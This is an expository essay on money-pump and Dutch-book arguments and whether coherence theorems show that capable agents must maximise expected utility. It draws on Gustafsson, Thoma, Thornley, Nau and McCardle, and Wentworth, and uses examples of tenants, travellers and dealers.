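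An agent that wants money as a means doesn't need equal buying and selling prices to avoid money pumps, but it might have reason to adopt them to avoid missing a guaranteed gain. Suppose the firm demands $3,000 to swap its van for a truck, and the same to swap a truck for a van. A dealer offers it a truck and $2,000 for its van, and would then give back the van and another $2,000 for the truck. The firm refuses. Accepting both offers would have left it with the same van and $4,000 more, so refusing was a dominated strategy, even though the firm paid nothing.

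This gives a capable agent a reason to close the gap between its prices, but only if it can foresee both offers. If the dealer offers only the truck and $2,000, the firm has to choose between that and a van. Our assumptions about waste don't determine which is better. The firm might be unable to rank them, and that might be why its demands are high.

Robert's case is different because his budget forces him to choose among all the options together, and he counts every life he could have saved as a loss. His choices therefore imply a price, not just a ceiling on what he will pay. Full maximising requires an agent to avoid bad trades and find every good one. Finding every good trade is much harder, since an agent can avoid bad trades by doing nothing.

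The round-trip theorem also bears on Thornley's objection, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that the usual theorems don't connect a failure to maximise with dominated strategies. It shows that an agent with inconsistent prices can be led into a sure loss, but it assumes the agent has a fixed limit for each swap and accepts any offer within that limit, without foresight. The theorem also doesn't cover risk, so it gives no reason to weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

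### What purchases reveal

Economists have proved a similar result about revealed preference, the study of what people want based on what they buy. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, illustrate it with a shopper who buys two goods, say bread and milk, on two occasions. On Monday a loaf costs $1 and a pint costs $2, and the shopper buys one loaf and two pints for $5. On Tuesday a loaf costs $2 and a pint costs $1, and the shopper buys two loaves and one pint, again for $5.

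Either day's basket would have cost $4 on the other day, so the shopper could have bought the same three loaves and three pints for $8 instead of $10. A trader who knew the shopper's plans could supply the basket the shopper wanted each day, buy the other, cheaper basket for stock, and end up with no stock and $2.

A record of purchases contains no money pump of this kind exactly when there is a function u such that every purchase maximises u(basket) minus the basket's cost. This is the same as maximising the value of the goods plus the money left over. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. Lanier and colleagues set out this general result and credit most of it to Donald Brown and Caterina Calsamiglia (2007) and Martin Browning (1989).

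Another equivalent condition is that the purchases have the highest total utility possible for what the shopper spent in total. This closely resembles Robert's problem, with days of shopping in place of wards. Lanier and colleagues also show that when there is a pump, the most a trader could extract equals the least utility, measured in money, that the shopper can have wasted.

The proof uses chains much as the round-trip theorem does. If you buy basket t when basket s would have been $3 cheaper, you show that you will pay at least $3 more to have t instead of s. These amounts replace the limits w. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (Castillo and Freer, 2021) extends the result to prices that change with the quantity bought, such as bulk discounts. It treats each purchase as a point in a network and uses shortest routes to assign the utilities.

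A shopper whose choices satisfy the inequality counts as a maximiser. Each purchase is a choice from everything on sale at that day's prices, so maximising only requires that the value of the chosen basket minus its cost be at least as high as for any other basket. The firm that owns a van faces a different kind of choice, because it can treat the van as special and demand a premium to give it up. Even for a shopper, the inequality can be easy to satisfy, since someone who never buys anything acts like a maximiser who places very little value on the goods.

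Failing the test doesn't always show that someone's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose you take a $30 taxi in a month when you are well paid, and turn down a $10 taxi in a month when you are short of money. Taking only the $10 taxi would have given you one ride for $20 less. But you may value a dollar more when you have fewer of them, and a utility function over both rides and money can describe both choices. Castillo and Freer give an example of data that fit a function of this more general kind but not a quasilinear one.

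In such cases, the agent doesn't trade at a single rate, because its limit w for each swap depends on how much money it has. This doesn't by itself allow anyone to pump the agent. If the agent has a single ranking of its whole position, including its money, and never accepts a trade to a lower-ranked position, it can't be led into a sure loss, where it ends up with the same goods and less money.

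There may still be waste if you could have moved money between the two months. If you knew a lean month was coming, you could have saved some of your pay until a dollar did as much good in one month as in the other, as Robert does with his wards. An agent that can save and borrow freely has less reason to let its prices shift, except when it learns something new about how much money it will have.

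### A measuring stick for utility

The AI researcher John Wentworth describes money in arguments like these as a "measuring stick of utility". He thinks anything that plays this role must add up across decisions, so that paying a dollar for each of two swaps means paying two dollars in total. More of it must also be better, other things equal.

In the round-trip theorem, we used the first condition to total the payments along a chain, and the second means that a positive total on a round trip is a loss. Neither condition requires every dollar to be worth the same to the agent, but the theorem does need limits that stay fixed as the agent spends.

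On Wentworth's account, an agent prefers X to Y if it uses up resources to get from Y to X. This gives him a reply to the objection that everything maximises some utility function, as a rock could be said to maximise the utility of lying still. If an agent spends three dollars on a series of pizza upgrades and ends up with the topping it started with, then either it has no utility function over toppings or it doesn't always prefer more money to less. We could still invent a utility function over its whole history of upgrades, but that wouldn't be a utility function over toppings. To learn something from the theorem, we have to say in advance what the agent has preferences over and which resource we are using to measure those preferences.

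Wentworth appeals to instrumental convergence to justify measuring in money or energy rather than paperclips. Because money and energy are so widely useful, he expects an agent that wastes them to be bad at steering the world towards any particular outcome. He grants that this argument is intuitive, not mathematical.

To make this idea mathematical, we would need a way to recognise resources that we don't already know about. For example, given a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics, we should be able to run a program that finds its resources. Wentworth wants a method that starts from the physics and doesn't assume which parts of the world are agents. It should also tell us something about the utility functions that those resources can measure. His essay leaves the problem open, but he told a reader that his next one would argue for a solution.

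Usefulness alone doesn't determine what counts as a resource. A screwdriver helps with many goals, but turning a screw doesn't use it up, so there is no amount spent to add up. Someone who knows how to raise money and organise people may achieve more than someone with a full bank account, and still has that knowledge after using it. Fuel does get used up, but it doesn't help an agent if an enemy has it. Counting only the fuel that the agent controls would require us to identify the agent before we could identify its resources.

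A world might also contain several resources with no common measure. Suppose a rover on a distant planet needs battery charge and drill bits, and can't buy either. One series of choices brings it back to where it started, except with one more drill bit and 10 fewer units of charge. We can't call this a loss without knowing what a drill bit is worth to the rover. But if it will also give up a drill bit to gain 6 units of charge, it loses 4 units for nothing by doing both. If it never makes the second exchange, its behaviour is consistent with valuing a drill bit at 10 units or at 1,000, and avoiding waste doesn't require it to have a more exact rate.

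Wentworth's later work includes a theorem that doesn't involve resources. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* is set in a world where the present state and the agent's action determine the next state, and only the state at some final time has value. This limits which utility functions we can invent, since we can't explain a detour by saying that the agent enjoyed it. But if every final state has the same value, every way of acting is optimal, so the theorem can be informative only when some final states are better than others.

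### Consistent for how long, and for what?

Some philosophers think rationality requires much less consistency than decision theorists usually suppose. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that an agent's preferences need to be coherent only within a single decision, relative to the goal it has adopted for that decision. If they had to be coherent across every possible decision, the agent would need an attitude to everything that might ever matter, including owning a donkey in a blue hat. Nobody can have all those attitudes, and Kim thinks a requirement nobody can meet doesn't apply to us.

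On this view, a goal determines which of your values matter and how to trade them off. Suppose you enter a marathon with the goal of finishing unless it would do you lasting damage. You should then rank finishing in temporary pain above dropping out healthy, and dropping out healthy above finishing with a permanent injury. If your goal were to finish no matter what, you should rank finishing with a permanent injury above dropping out. You value health and success in both cases, and each set of trade-offs is coherent given its goal.

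Kim applies this to an experiment on job offers. Most of the students preferred a salary of $36,500 with 5 days of holiday to $31,500 with 15 days. But when the experimenters asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday as good as the $31,500 job, most of them named a figure above $36,500. Kim suggests that someone who gave both answers might have been thinking about saving for the future in one task and about travelling in the other. Their preferences could then be coherent within each task.

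A student who names $38,500, for example, might still lose money. Suppose her employer already pays her that much, with 5 days of holiday. The employer could offer her 15 days at $31,500 instead, and her answer implies she wouldn't object. The employer could then offer her $36,500 with 5 days, which she prefers. She would then have the same holiday as before and earn $2,000 less.

Kim still sees a problem here. We can also ask whether someone chose their goal well, and whether they have a sensible strategy for choosing goals across a range of decisions. A person who is indifferent between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which comes with a flogging, may be coherent relative to the goal of making money, but they should have adopted a broader goal. The student has no coherent strategy for evaluating jobs, and Kim calls people like her "flip-floppers". Kim can criticise her for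 lacking that strategy, but not for the preferences she had within either task.

The argument about resources helps explain which inconsistencies are costly. Kim describes a man who prefers seafood to steak when he plans his holidays and steak to seafood when he chooses lunch. If he never pays to swap one for the other, nobody can use this inconsistency to take his money. The student's inconsistency is costly because the same dollars count in both tasks. An agent that wants money as a means therefore has a reason to be consistent across decisions that draw on the same money, whatever its goal in each. This is more consistency than Kim's minimal standard requires, but far less than coherence across all its decisions.

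It is also easier to achieve. Once Robert has found the right price, he can tell every ward to pay for any treatment that saves a life for less than $500,000. The heart ward's staff can then decide what to do without thinking about the cancer ward, because the price reflects what the money could do elsewhere. Finding the price takes work, and Robert will have to revise it when costs change. The method also relies on the wards affecting each other only through the budget. If research in the cancer ward also helps heart patients, its staff need to know that as well as the price.

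## What changes when outcomes are uncertain?

The round-trip theorem covers swaps between things an agent can have for certain, but much of what agents buy is uncertain. For example, a delivery firm that insures its van pays now for money it will get only if the van crashes. Step 3 of the argument has to cover such deals too, and it isn't obvious that an agent that avoids sure losses on them must also maximise expected utility.

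### Tickets that don't add up

The agent that paid $1.30 for a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails, which together return a dollar, priced each ticket at its degree of belief that the ticket would win. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains why we would expect this. If x is your degree of belief that a ticket will pay a dollar, and the ticket otherwise pays nothing, its expected payoff is x × $1 + (1 − x) × $0 = $x. If the agent gave heads 40 per cent and tails 30 per cent, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from it. The agent would receive 70 cents and owe a dollar however the coin landed.

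The same method works when an agent's probabilities don't add up in other ways. Suppose an agent thinks a die has a 1/6 chance of landing on five, a 1/6 chance of landing on six, and a 1/2 chance of landing on five or six. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays $1 on "five or six" for 50 cents, then buys two tickets from the agent, one that pays $1 on five and one that pays $1 on six, for about 33 cents in total. The payouts cancel however the die lands, so the agent loses about 17 cents.

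Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, argues that the sure loss only illustrates what is wrong with such an agent, which is that it puts two different prices on the same thing. The separate tickets on five and six together pay out in exactly the same circumstances as the ticket on "five or six". On this reading, which Armendt takes from a 1926 remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, the agent has this flaw whether or not it ever meets a bookmaker.

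However, the argument assumes that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values. Armendt considers someone who has $2 and wants to take a $6 taxi, but could get home by bus for $1. They will risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands six, and they would make the same bet on five. They won't make both bets, because if they lost both they would have to walk. The two bets together are therefore worth less to them than the sum of their separate values, but a bookmaker can't exploit this, because the person considers what they already have at stake before accepting another bet.

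Armendt replies that anyone who gives extra weight to compounded losses should already have objected to the assumption that they would bet at the same odds whatever the stakes. That assumption is reasonable when the stakes are small compared with what the agent owns. Losing $2 instead of $1 hardly matters to someone with $2,000 in the bank. Armendt doesn't claim to have proved that values always add.

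### A price for every state of the world

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, set out a general result that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. They describe a gamble G as a list of gains and losses, one for each of finitely many states of the world. They assume that the agent accepts any gamble that can't lose, that it will accept an acceptable gamble at any scale, and that if it accepts two gambles separately it will accept them together. The theorem is:

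The gambles an agent accepts cannot be combined to lose money in every state if and only if there are non-negative prices q(s) that add up to 1 such that every accepted gamble G satisfies q(s₁)G(s₁) + … + q(sₙ)G(sₙ) ≥ 0, where G(s) is the gamble's payoff in state s.

We can think of q(s) as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar in state s and nothing otherwise. The prices add up to 1 because a full set of tickets pays a dollar whatever happens.

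Such prices protect the agent from accepting gambles that together lose money in every state. If every accepted gamble is worth at least zero at these prices, so is any combination of them, but a combination that lost money in every state would be worth less than zero.

For the converse, suppose the only states are rain and dry weather. We can plot each gamble as a point, with its payoff in rain on one axis and in dry weather on the other. The accepted gambles fill a wedge with its tip at zero, because the agent will scale them up and add them. The wedge includes every point where neither payoff is negative. If it includes no point where both payoffs are negative, we can draw a straight line through zero that has the whole wedge on one side. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the two prices.

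More than one set of prices can fit the agent's behaviour. If the agent will buy a rain ticket for up to 50 cents but won't sell one for less than 70, any price in between fits. Nau and McCardle deliberately don't assume that the agent has an exact price for every gamble. As with the round-trip theorem, an agent that refuses every gamble it could lose is safe, and every set of prices fits its behaviour.

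An agent can even be safe from exploitation while making choices that no assignment of probabilities explains. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses an example from Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely.

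Suppose an agent with these preferences will pay 33 cents for a dollar ticket on red, 20 cents for one on black, 66 cents for one on "black or yellow" and 53 cents for one on "red or yellow". If we price each colour at a third of a dollar, none of these tickets costs more than it is worth. The theorem therefore implies that no set of these purchases is certain to lose money.

The agent does have to look at everything it holds before agreeing to a swap, as the person with the bus fare did, or it can lose money. Suppose it holds a ticket on black and a ticket on "red or yellow", so it will get a dollar whichever ball comes out. If it pays a penny to swap the black ticket for a red one, and another penny to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", it will still get a dollar but will have spent two cents.

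### What the prices leave out

State prices look like probabilities, but they also reflect how much the agent needs money in each state. Suppose an ice cream seller thinks there is an even chance of rain tomorrow. Rain would ruin her takings, so an extra dollar would do her twice as much good if it rained. Write p(s) for the probability of a state and v(s) for the value of an extra dollar in it. For small bets, the price is

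q(s) = p(s)v(s) ÷ [p(s₁)v(s₁) + … + p(sₙ)v(sₙ)].

Multiplying p by v gives 1/2 × 2 = 1 for rain and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for dry weather. Dividing each by their total, 3/2, gives prices of 2/3 and 1/3. The seller will therefore pay up to about 67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

Her neighbour works indoors and values a dollar the same in any weather, but thinks the chance of rain is 2/3. He will accept exactly the same small bets as she does, so we can't tell from the bets alone who thinks rain is more likely and who values money more when it rains. They may still behave differently elsewhere. If each is planning a picnic that is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is below 60 per cent, the seller will go and her neighbour will stay at home.

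We could separate belief from need by offering bets that pay in something other than money, such as hot meals, but only if we already know that a hot meal is worth the same to the seller in rain and in sunshine.

Nau and McCardle (1991) call prices like these "risk-neutral probabilities" and treat them as the quantities we can observe in an economy. They argue that individuals appear to optimise deliberately because they have adapted to the market. For example, someone who would pay 75 cents for a rain ticket that costs 67 can keep buying until an extra dollar if it rains is worth less to them, and they would pay only 67 cents for another ticket. The price they would pay then reflects the market as well as the buyer.

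For an agent that wants money as a means, avoiding Dutch books therefore gives us prices for small bets, but not separate probabilities and utilities. This is weaker than expected utility. Unlike the independence axiom, it also doesn't determine how the agent should weigh large risks.

### Paying to tie your own hands

Under independence, a chance event that might cancel a choice shouldn't reverse the agent's preference. Gustafsson gives an example of someone who violates independence. They prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a one in three chance of $3 million to a two in three chance of $1 million, because they might get nothing either way and $3 million is a better prize.

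The conflict appears if this person has to roll a die before making the original choice. On a five or six, they get nothing. Otherwise, they choose between $1 million and an even chance of $3 million. Before the roll, choosing the million gives them a two in three chance of $1 million, and choosing the coin toss gives them a one in three chance of $3 million. Adding the die roll reverses their preference, even though it doesn't change what either option offers if they get to choose.

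Many people have preferences with this structure. In the economist Maurice Allais's example, they prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

Gustafsson's money pump for independence works on agents that use foresight. We can illustrate it with the die. The agent starts with the coin toss for $3 million, which it gets only if the die lands on one to four. The trades then go as follows:

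1. Before anyone rolls the die, a dealer offers to lock in the agent's position for $100.
2. If the agent declines and the die lands on one to four, the dealer offers to replace the coin toss with $1 million for certain.

The agent can predict that it would accept the million, so declining the first offer means choosing a two in three chance of $1 million. It prefers a one in three chance of $3 million, and we can suppose the preference is strong enough that it pays the $100. It then ends up where it started, minus $100, however the die and the coin land. It could have kept its original position for free by declining both offers.

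One way to escape is to make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. The agent plans to decline both offers. If the die lands on one to four, it keeps the coin toss, even though by then it would rather have the million.

Gustafsson argues that no version of resolute choice saves the agent's preferences. If the agent acts against its preference when the dealer offers the million, he thinks it is irrational, because its preferences should already include everything it cares about. If making the plan changes its preferences, it avoids exploitation only by giving up the preferences that made it exploitable. And if making the plan removes its ability to accept the million, it has an option that the original set-up didn't include, and the dealer could charge for it.

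The agent might instead value keeping to its plans as an end in itself. Gustafsson objects that whatever reasons it had for the plan no longer apply once the die has landed. Caring that it could once have avoided a loss is like caring about a sunk cost. He also considers agents that follow a plan only when they don't prefer to depart from it. Such a policy doesn't help here, because the agent prefers the million.

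These objections are about what is rational, but step 3 of the argument is about what a capable agent will do. A program could pick the best complete plan at the start and then carry it out. It would keep its $100 whether or not we call it rational.

### Thoma's dilemma

The philosopher Johanna Thoma thinks the case for independence depends on an ambiguity about what an agent ultimately wants. The agent might care about gambles in themselves, such as liking a safe bet because it is safe. Or it might ultimately care only about outcomes, such as how much money it ends up with, and treat gambles just as means to those outcomes.

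If attitudes to prospects count, the agent that paid $100 did as well as it could at the time, given what it expected to do later. If it had declined and then taken the million, it would have got the prospect it most wanted at that point. So we have no grounds for calling it irrational. Thoma points out that we would also lose the grounds for much weaker criticisms. For example, someone who loved certainty enough could reasonably choose a guaranteed poor result over a gamble that was certain to turn out better.

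Now suppose only outcomes count. Paying the $100 was a mistake, because it left the agent with less money whatever happened. But the agent's preferences between gambles no longer settle what it should do. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and can either keep 40 or toss a fair coin for 100. It isn't clear which choice serves its desire better, so she thinks either is permissible. In the same way, the agent is permitted to keep the coin toss for $3 million even if it would prefer the million.

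The agent could also decline to pay the $100 and then accept the million. That goes against its initial preference, but no other plan would leave it better off in every case. Both courses avoid the sure loss, and neither requires preferences that satisfy independence. Thoma concludes that we can't both fault the agent and show that obeying independence is the only way to avoid the loss.

She doesn't say which standard is right. Judging by outcomes is natural for an agent that wants money only as a means. Such an agent has good reason not to pay the dealer, and obeying independence is one way to make sure it doesn't. But if it can stick to a plan, it can keep its money without maximising expected utility.

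### A penny for any risk, however small

Money pumps give even less support to continuity. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the sake of the second bar. This refusal violates continuity, which requires them to accept a small enough risk.

Bales explains how someone might try to exploit an agent like this. The agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of the terrible outcome, a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk, or any smaller risk. A dealer could therefore charge it a penny to remove a one in a billion risk, which will almost certainly make no difference to the outcome.

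But the agent gets something it wants for its penny, a lower risk. Gustafsson grants that calling this irrational may be less plausible than calling it irrational to accept a sure loss, though he still finds the principle against it compelling. He adds that an agent with an infinitely strong preference would presumably pay any finite sum for the tiniest improvement in its chances, which seems fanatical.

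Bales doubts that advanced AI systems would have to avoid such behaviour. He imagines a system that gives infinite weight to preventing the suffering of infinitely many people. The system might still refuse to pay £100 to a stranger who promised it infinite value, because the stranger could be lying and the money might do more for the same end if spent elsewhere.

This suggests that an agent's choices can still be consistent in many ways without continuity. An agent that puts safety before everything else would waste money if it paid a penny to remove a one in a billion risk when the same penny could remove a one in a million risk. It therefore has a reason to spend its safety budget at a consistent rate, much as Robert spends the hospital's. But it will not trade safety for candy at any rate. To describe its preferences, we need two numbers for each prospect, one for the risk of death and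 one for the candy, and we compare the candy only when the risks of death are exactly equal.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

These gaps explain why it matters what the theorems behind the ambitious claim actually establish. In his 2023 survey, Thornley goes through the ones people most often cite:

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Preferences between gambles with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms | The agent is an as-if maximiser of expected utility |
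| Savage | Preferences satisfy another set of axioms | The same, with probabilities constructed from the preferences |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Preferences satisfy a further set of axioms | The agent is an as-if maximiser |
| Dutch book | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | It is open to a sure loss exactly when those beliefs break the laws of probability |
| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms | They have the same structure as probabilities |
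| Complete class | Preferences are already complete and transitive | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero |

Only the Dutch book and complete class theorems involve losses or dominated strategies. Thornley argues that Dutch books constrain only beliefs, and that the complete class theorem assumes much of what a coherence theorem is supposed to prove. Money pumps do concern preferences, but he points out that they aren't theorems. They require substantive assumptions about how the agent chooses, and he rejects one of these in defending agents with incomplete preferences.

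Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, where he thinks Omohundro overlooked both completeness and continuity. He adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms depend on completeness. That is too sweeping for independence, because Gustafsson's pump with the die doesn't need completeness. Gustafsson needs it for a stronger version of the axiom, which also rules out preferring A to B while being indifferent between a chance of A and the same chance of B.

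The no-arbitrage theorem is a better candidate for a coherence theorem, because it links avoiding a sure loss to consistent prices and doesn't assume completeness. But Nau and McCardle assume that acceptable gambles remain acceptable when combined. In the equivalent version about preferences, they assume transitivity and a form of independence, so their theorem can't show that an agent must satisfy independence to avoid a loss.

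Some people replied to Thornley that the result he wanted follows trivially from the complete class theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems* mentions this reply but says it is unclear exactly what the result was supposed to be, so it states a precise conjecture. A single player takes a series of actions without knowing some fact about the world. The player may be unable to compare some outcomes, but its preferences are transitive. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well whatever the unknown fact is, and better in at least one case. The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function that respects the player's preferences.

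The conjecture is false. Suppose the hidden fact is one of infinitely many whole numbers. You can refuse to play and get nothing, or pick a number. If you pick the hidden number you lose, and otherwise you win. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number you pick might be the hidden one.

But no expected utility maximiser would refuse. Suppose losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. The probabilities of all the numbers add up to 1, so some numbers must have a probability below one in two million. Picking one of them has positive expected utility. The same reasoning works for any finite loss.

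The counterexample relies on there being infinitely many numbers. If there were only ten, all equally likely, and losing were ten times as bad as winning is good, picking a number would have an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. Refusing would then maximise expected utility.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* reports that the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for games in which only the first action matters. The paper leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

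One commenter objected that avoiding dominated strategies is too low a standard. A player that turns down every bet it could possibly lose is never dominated in the number game, but it passes up good bets. Calling a bet good, however, assumes that the player already has odds for it, and the theorem was supposed to prove that it must have them. Another commenter guessed that undominated strategies would come closer to maximising expected utility as environments became richer. Nobody in the discussion proved this, and the participants didn't agree on how to measure richness.

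## What happens if the agent's preferences run in a circle?

An agent with cyclic preferences prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it can't rank every certain outcome, as an agent that violates only independence or continuity still can. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro described a traveller who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. (Yudkowsky's version has San Jose instead of Palo Alto.) The traveller keeps driving in a circle, using up time and energy for no benefit.

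Suppose we give this traveller the instrumental goal of saving money. For each leg it can take a taxi for $45 or an equally good one for $30, and it always takes the cheaper one. After three rides it has saved $45 by comparing fares, but it has spent $90 and is back in Palo Alto.

A traveller that wants to save money still has a reason to take each ride. It wants money for what money can buy, and each ride buys a move to a city it prefers. The waste appears only when we add up the whole trip. If the traveller would pay up to $50 for each leg, its limits for the round trip add up to $150. By the round-trip theorem, no assignment of values to the three cities fits those limits. A traveller that is good at saving money pays less for the round trip, but its preferences still run in a circle.

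### Reasons for going in circles

Cyclic preferences needn't come from confusion. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives the example of a tenant choosing between three flats with the same rent:

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 100 m² | a brick wall | 30 minutes |
| C | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |

The tenant prefers A to B because its shorter commute and better view outweigh its smaller size. She prefers B to C because it is larger and closer to work, and C to A because it is larger and has a better view. In each comparison, she prefers the flat that is better in two of the three respects. Committees that vote by majority can have circular preferences for a similar reason.

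Longer circles are possible too. In a puzzle that Warren Quinn published in 1990, you wear a device that gives you electric shocks. It has 1,000 settings, from no pain to excruciating pain, and you get $10,000 for each setting you go up. You can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so you always prefer the higher one. But at the top you would give up all the money to return to the first setting. If someone charged you all the money plus $25 to go back, you would end up free of pain but $25 poorer than when you started.

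*Money-Pump Arguments* mentions a case from population ethics. Many people think it would be better to add a great many lives barely worth living to a large, very happy population. They think it would be better still if everyone in this larger population had a life barely worth living, but total well-being were higher and the worst off were slightly better off. Yet they prefer the original population to this last one.

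There is some reason to hold each preference in these examples, so a defender of cyclic preferences can ask why we should give one up just to get a tidy ranking. The usual answer is that keeping them all can cost the agent money.

### The standard pump

Gustafsson credits Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes with publishing the first example of a money pump in 1955. In their example, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

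The tenant can lose money in the same way. She starts with flat A, and a rental agency makes her three offers:

1. She can swap A for C.
2. If she accepts, she can swap C for B.
3. If she accepts again, she can swap B for A by paying $25.

If she treats each offer as the only one she will ever get, she accepts all three. She then has the flat she started with and $25 less.

Making a plan doesn't help if she never asks whether she will follow it. She might decide at the start to accept two swaps and stop at B. But when the third offer comes, she prefers A with $25 less to B, so she pays.

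With foresight, she works backwards from the last offer. She knows she would accept it, so swapping C for B would leave her with A and $25 less. She prefers C to that, so she will refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and ending up with C, and she accepts it and stops there.

She has lost no money and has a flat she prefers to the one she started with. Her preferences are as circular as before.

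### Pumps designed for foresight

The tenant escaped because refusing an offer ended the trading. In a pump that Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2000, the dealer repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. The agent can no longer stop at C by refusing once, because it will get another chance to swap and will take it. Gustafsson works out that an agent with foresight accepts all three offers and pays.

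The traveller is in a similar position, because staying at home today doesn't stop it from calling a taxi tomorrow. Suppose it can take one taxi a day for 30 days, and cares only about its money and where it is at the end of the month. Each taxi costs $30, which it would pay to end up one city further round the circle. On the last day, it will take a taxi wherever it is. The day before, it knows this, so it expects a ride that day to leave it one city further round at the end of the month, and it takes a taxi then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The traveller therefore takes 30 taxis, spends $900, and finishes in the city where it started, even though it foresaw the whole journey.

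This kind of reasoning may rely too much on the agent's trust in itself. To decide what to do now, the agent has to predict what it would do after choices that are irrational by that same reasoning. If it had already made one irrational choice, it might well make another. Gustafsson shows that predicting such mistakes can lead the agent to refuse Rabinowicz's first offer and keep its money.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed a further pump in 2020 to avoid this problem. The tenant again starts with A, and accepting any of the following offers ends the trading:

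1. She can pay the dealer $25 to go away, and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So at the first offer, she can either pay $25 to keep A or end up with B. She pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

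Every choice this reasoning recommends ends the trading, so we don't have to assume that the agent would choose well after a mistake. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson raises the payment above $1,000,000, as long as small changes in the agent's wealth don't affect its preferences between the flats.

This pump requires the usual conditions, that the agent knows the set-up and would pay something for what it prefers. The agent must also care at each point only about what it can still get, and the offers must be possible. The last condition may not hold in the population case, since it isn't obvious that anyone could offer to swap one population for another in the required order.

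Gustafsson doesn't assume that agents are likely to meet such a dealer, because he thinks being rational shouldn't depend on luck. He adds that his argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. But to predict that an agent will lose money, we need to know what it is likely to meet. The tenant loses her $25 only if a dealer knows her preferences and convinces her that the later offers are real, while the traveller will lose money as long as there are taxis to take.

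Another objection is that people with sensible preferences can also be money-pumped. Suppose a dealer offers you $1, then $2, then $3, and so on without end. You can stop at any point and keep the money, but if you accept every increase, you have to return it all and pay an extra dollar. Each increase looks worth accepting. Gustafsson replies that if you expected to accept all the later increases, you would foresee losing a dollar and refuse to start. He grants that wherever you stop, you miss a larger sum you could have had. He therefore treats paying for something you could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a sure gain.

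### Refusing to pay

In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed a rule that would protect the tenant from the dealer who charges $25 to go away. The rule tells an agent to avoid, where possible, any option that might lead to an outcome it wouldn't have picked from the full list. The tenant wouldn't pick A with $25 less from a list that also included A, B and C, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson notes that the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden had suggested a similar idea in 2001.

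The tenant then accepts the dealer's second offer and swaps A for B. She likes B less than A, so refusing to pay hasn't got her what she wanted, but she has kept her money.

Gustafsson objects that the backward reasoning still shows that refusing the first offer is irrational. Ahmed answers that the agent avoids exploitation anyway. Gustafsson fairly calls this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, but it matters for whether a capable agent will keep its money.

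Ahmed's rule doesn't always work. Suppose, as in another of Gustafsson's pumps, that the tenant starts with a lottery ticket, which gives her an equal chance of each flat. A dealer offers to leave her alone for $25. If she refuses, the dealer will wait for the draw and then offer, for $50, to swap the flat she wins for the one she prefers to it. She knows she would accept, whichever flat she won. She therefore has an equal chance of ending up with each flat whether she pays now or refuses, but refusing costs her $50 and paying now costs only $25.

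She wouldn't pick either of these from a list that included the free ticket, so the rule gives her no basis for choosing between them. She pays the $25, which she could have kept by refusing both offers.

An agent that can stick to a plan escapes this pump too. The tenant can decide to refuse every offer and then refuse them all, even when she would rather accept. The traveller can decide to spend the month in Palo Alto and save $900. As with the agent and the die, Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice don't show that such an agent will lose money.

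### Does the tenant fail by her own standards?

If we judge the tenant only by her preferences between complete outcomes, it is hard to say why paying $25 for a flat she could have kept for free is worse than her other choices, even though it looks like an obvious mistake. Whichever flat she ends up with, she would prefer another.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes concluded that cyclic preferences make rational choice impossible, because a rational agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. Thoma replies that this rule suits agents whose preferences form a ranking. We can't assume the rule to prove that everyone's preferences should form a ranking. The tenant may simply need a different rule.

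Thoma considers a rule that Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1972. The tenant may choose any option in the smallest group such that she doesn't prefer anything outside the group to anything in it. If the options are A, B, C and a tiny windowless flat with a two-hour commute, she may choose A, B or C but not the windowless flat.

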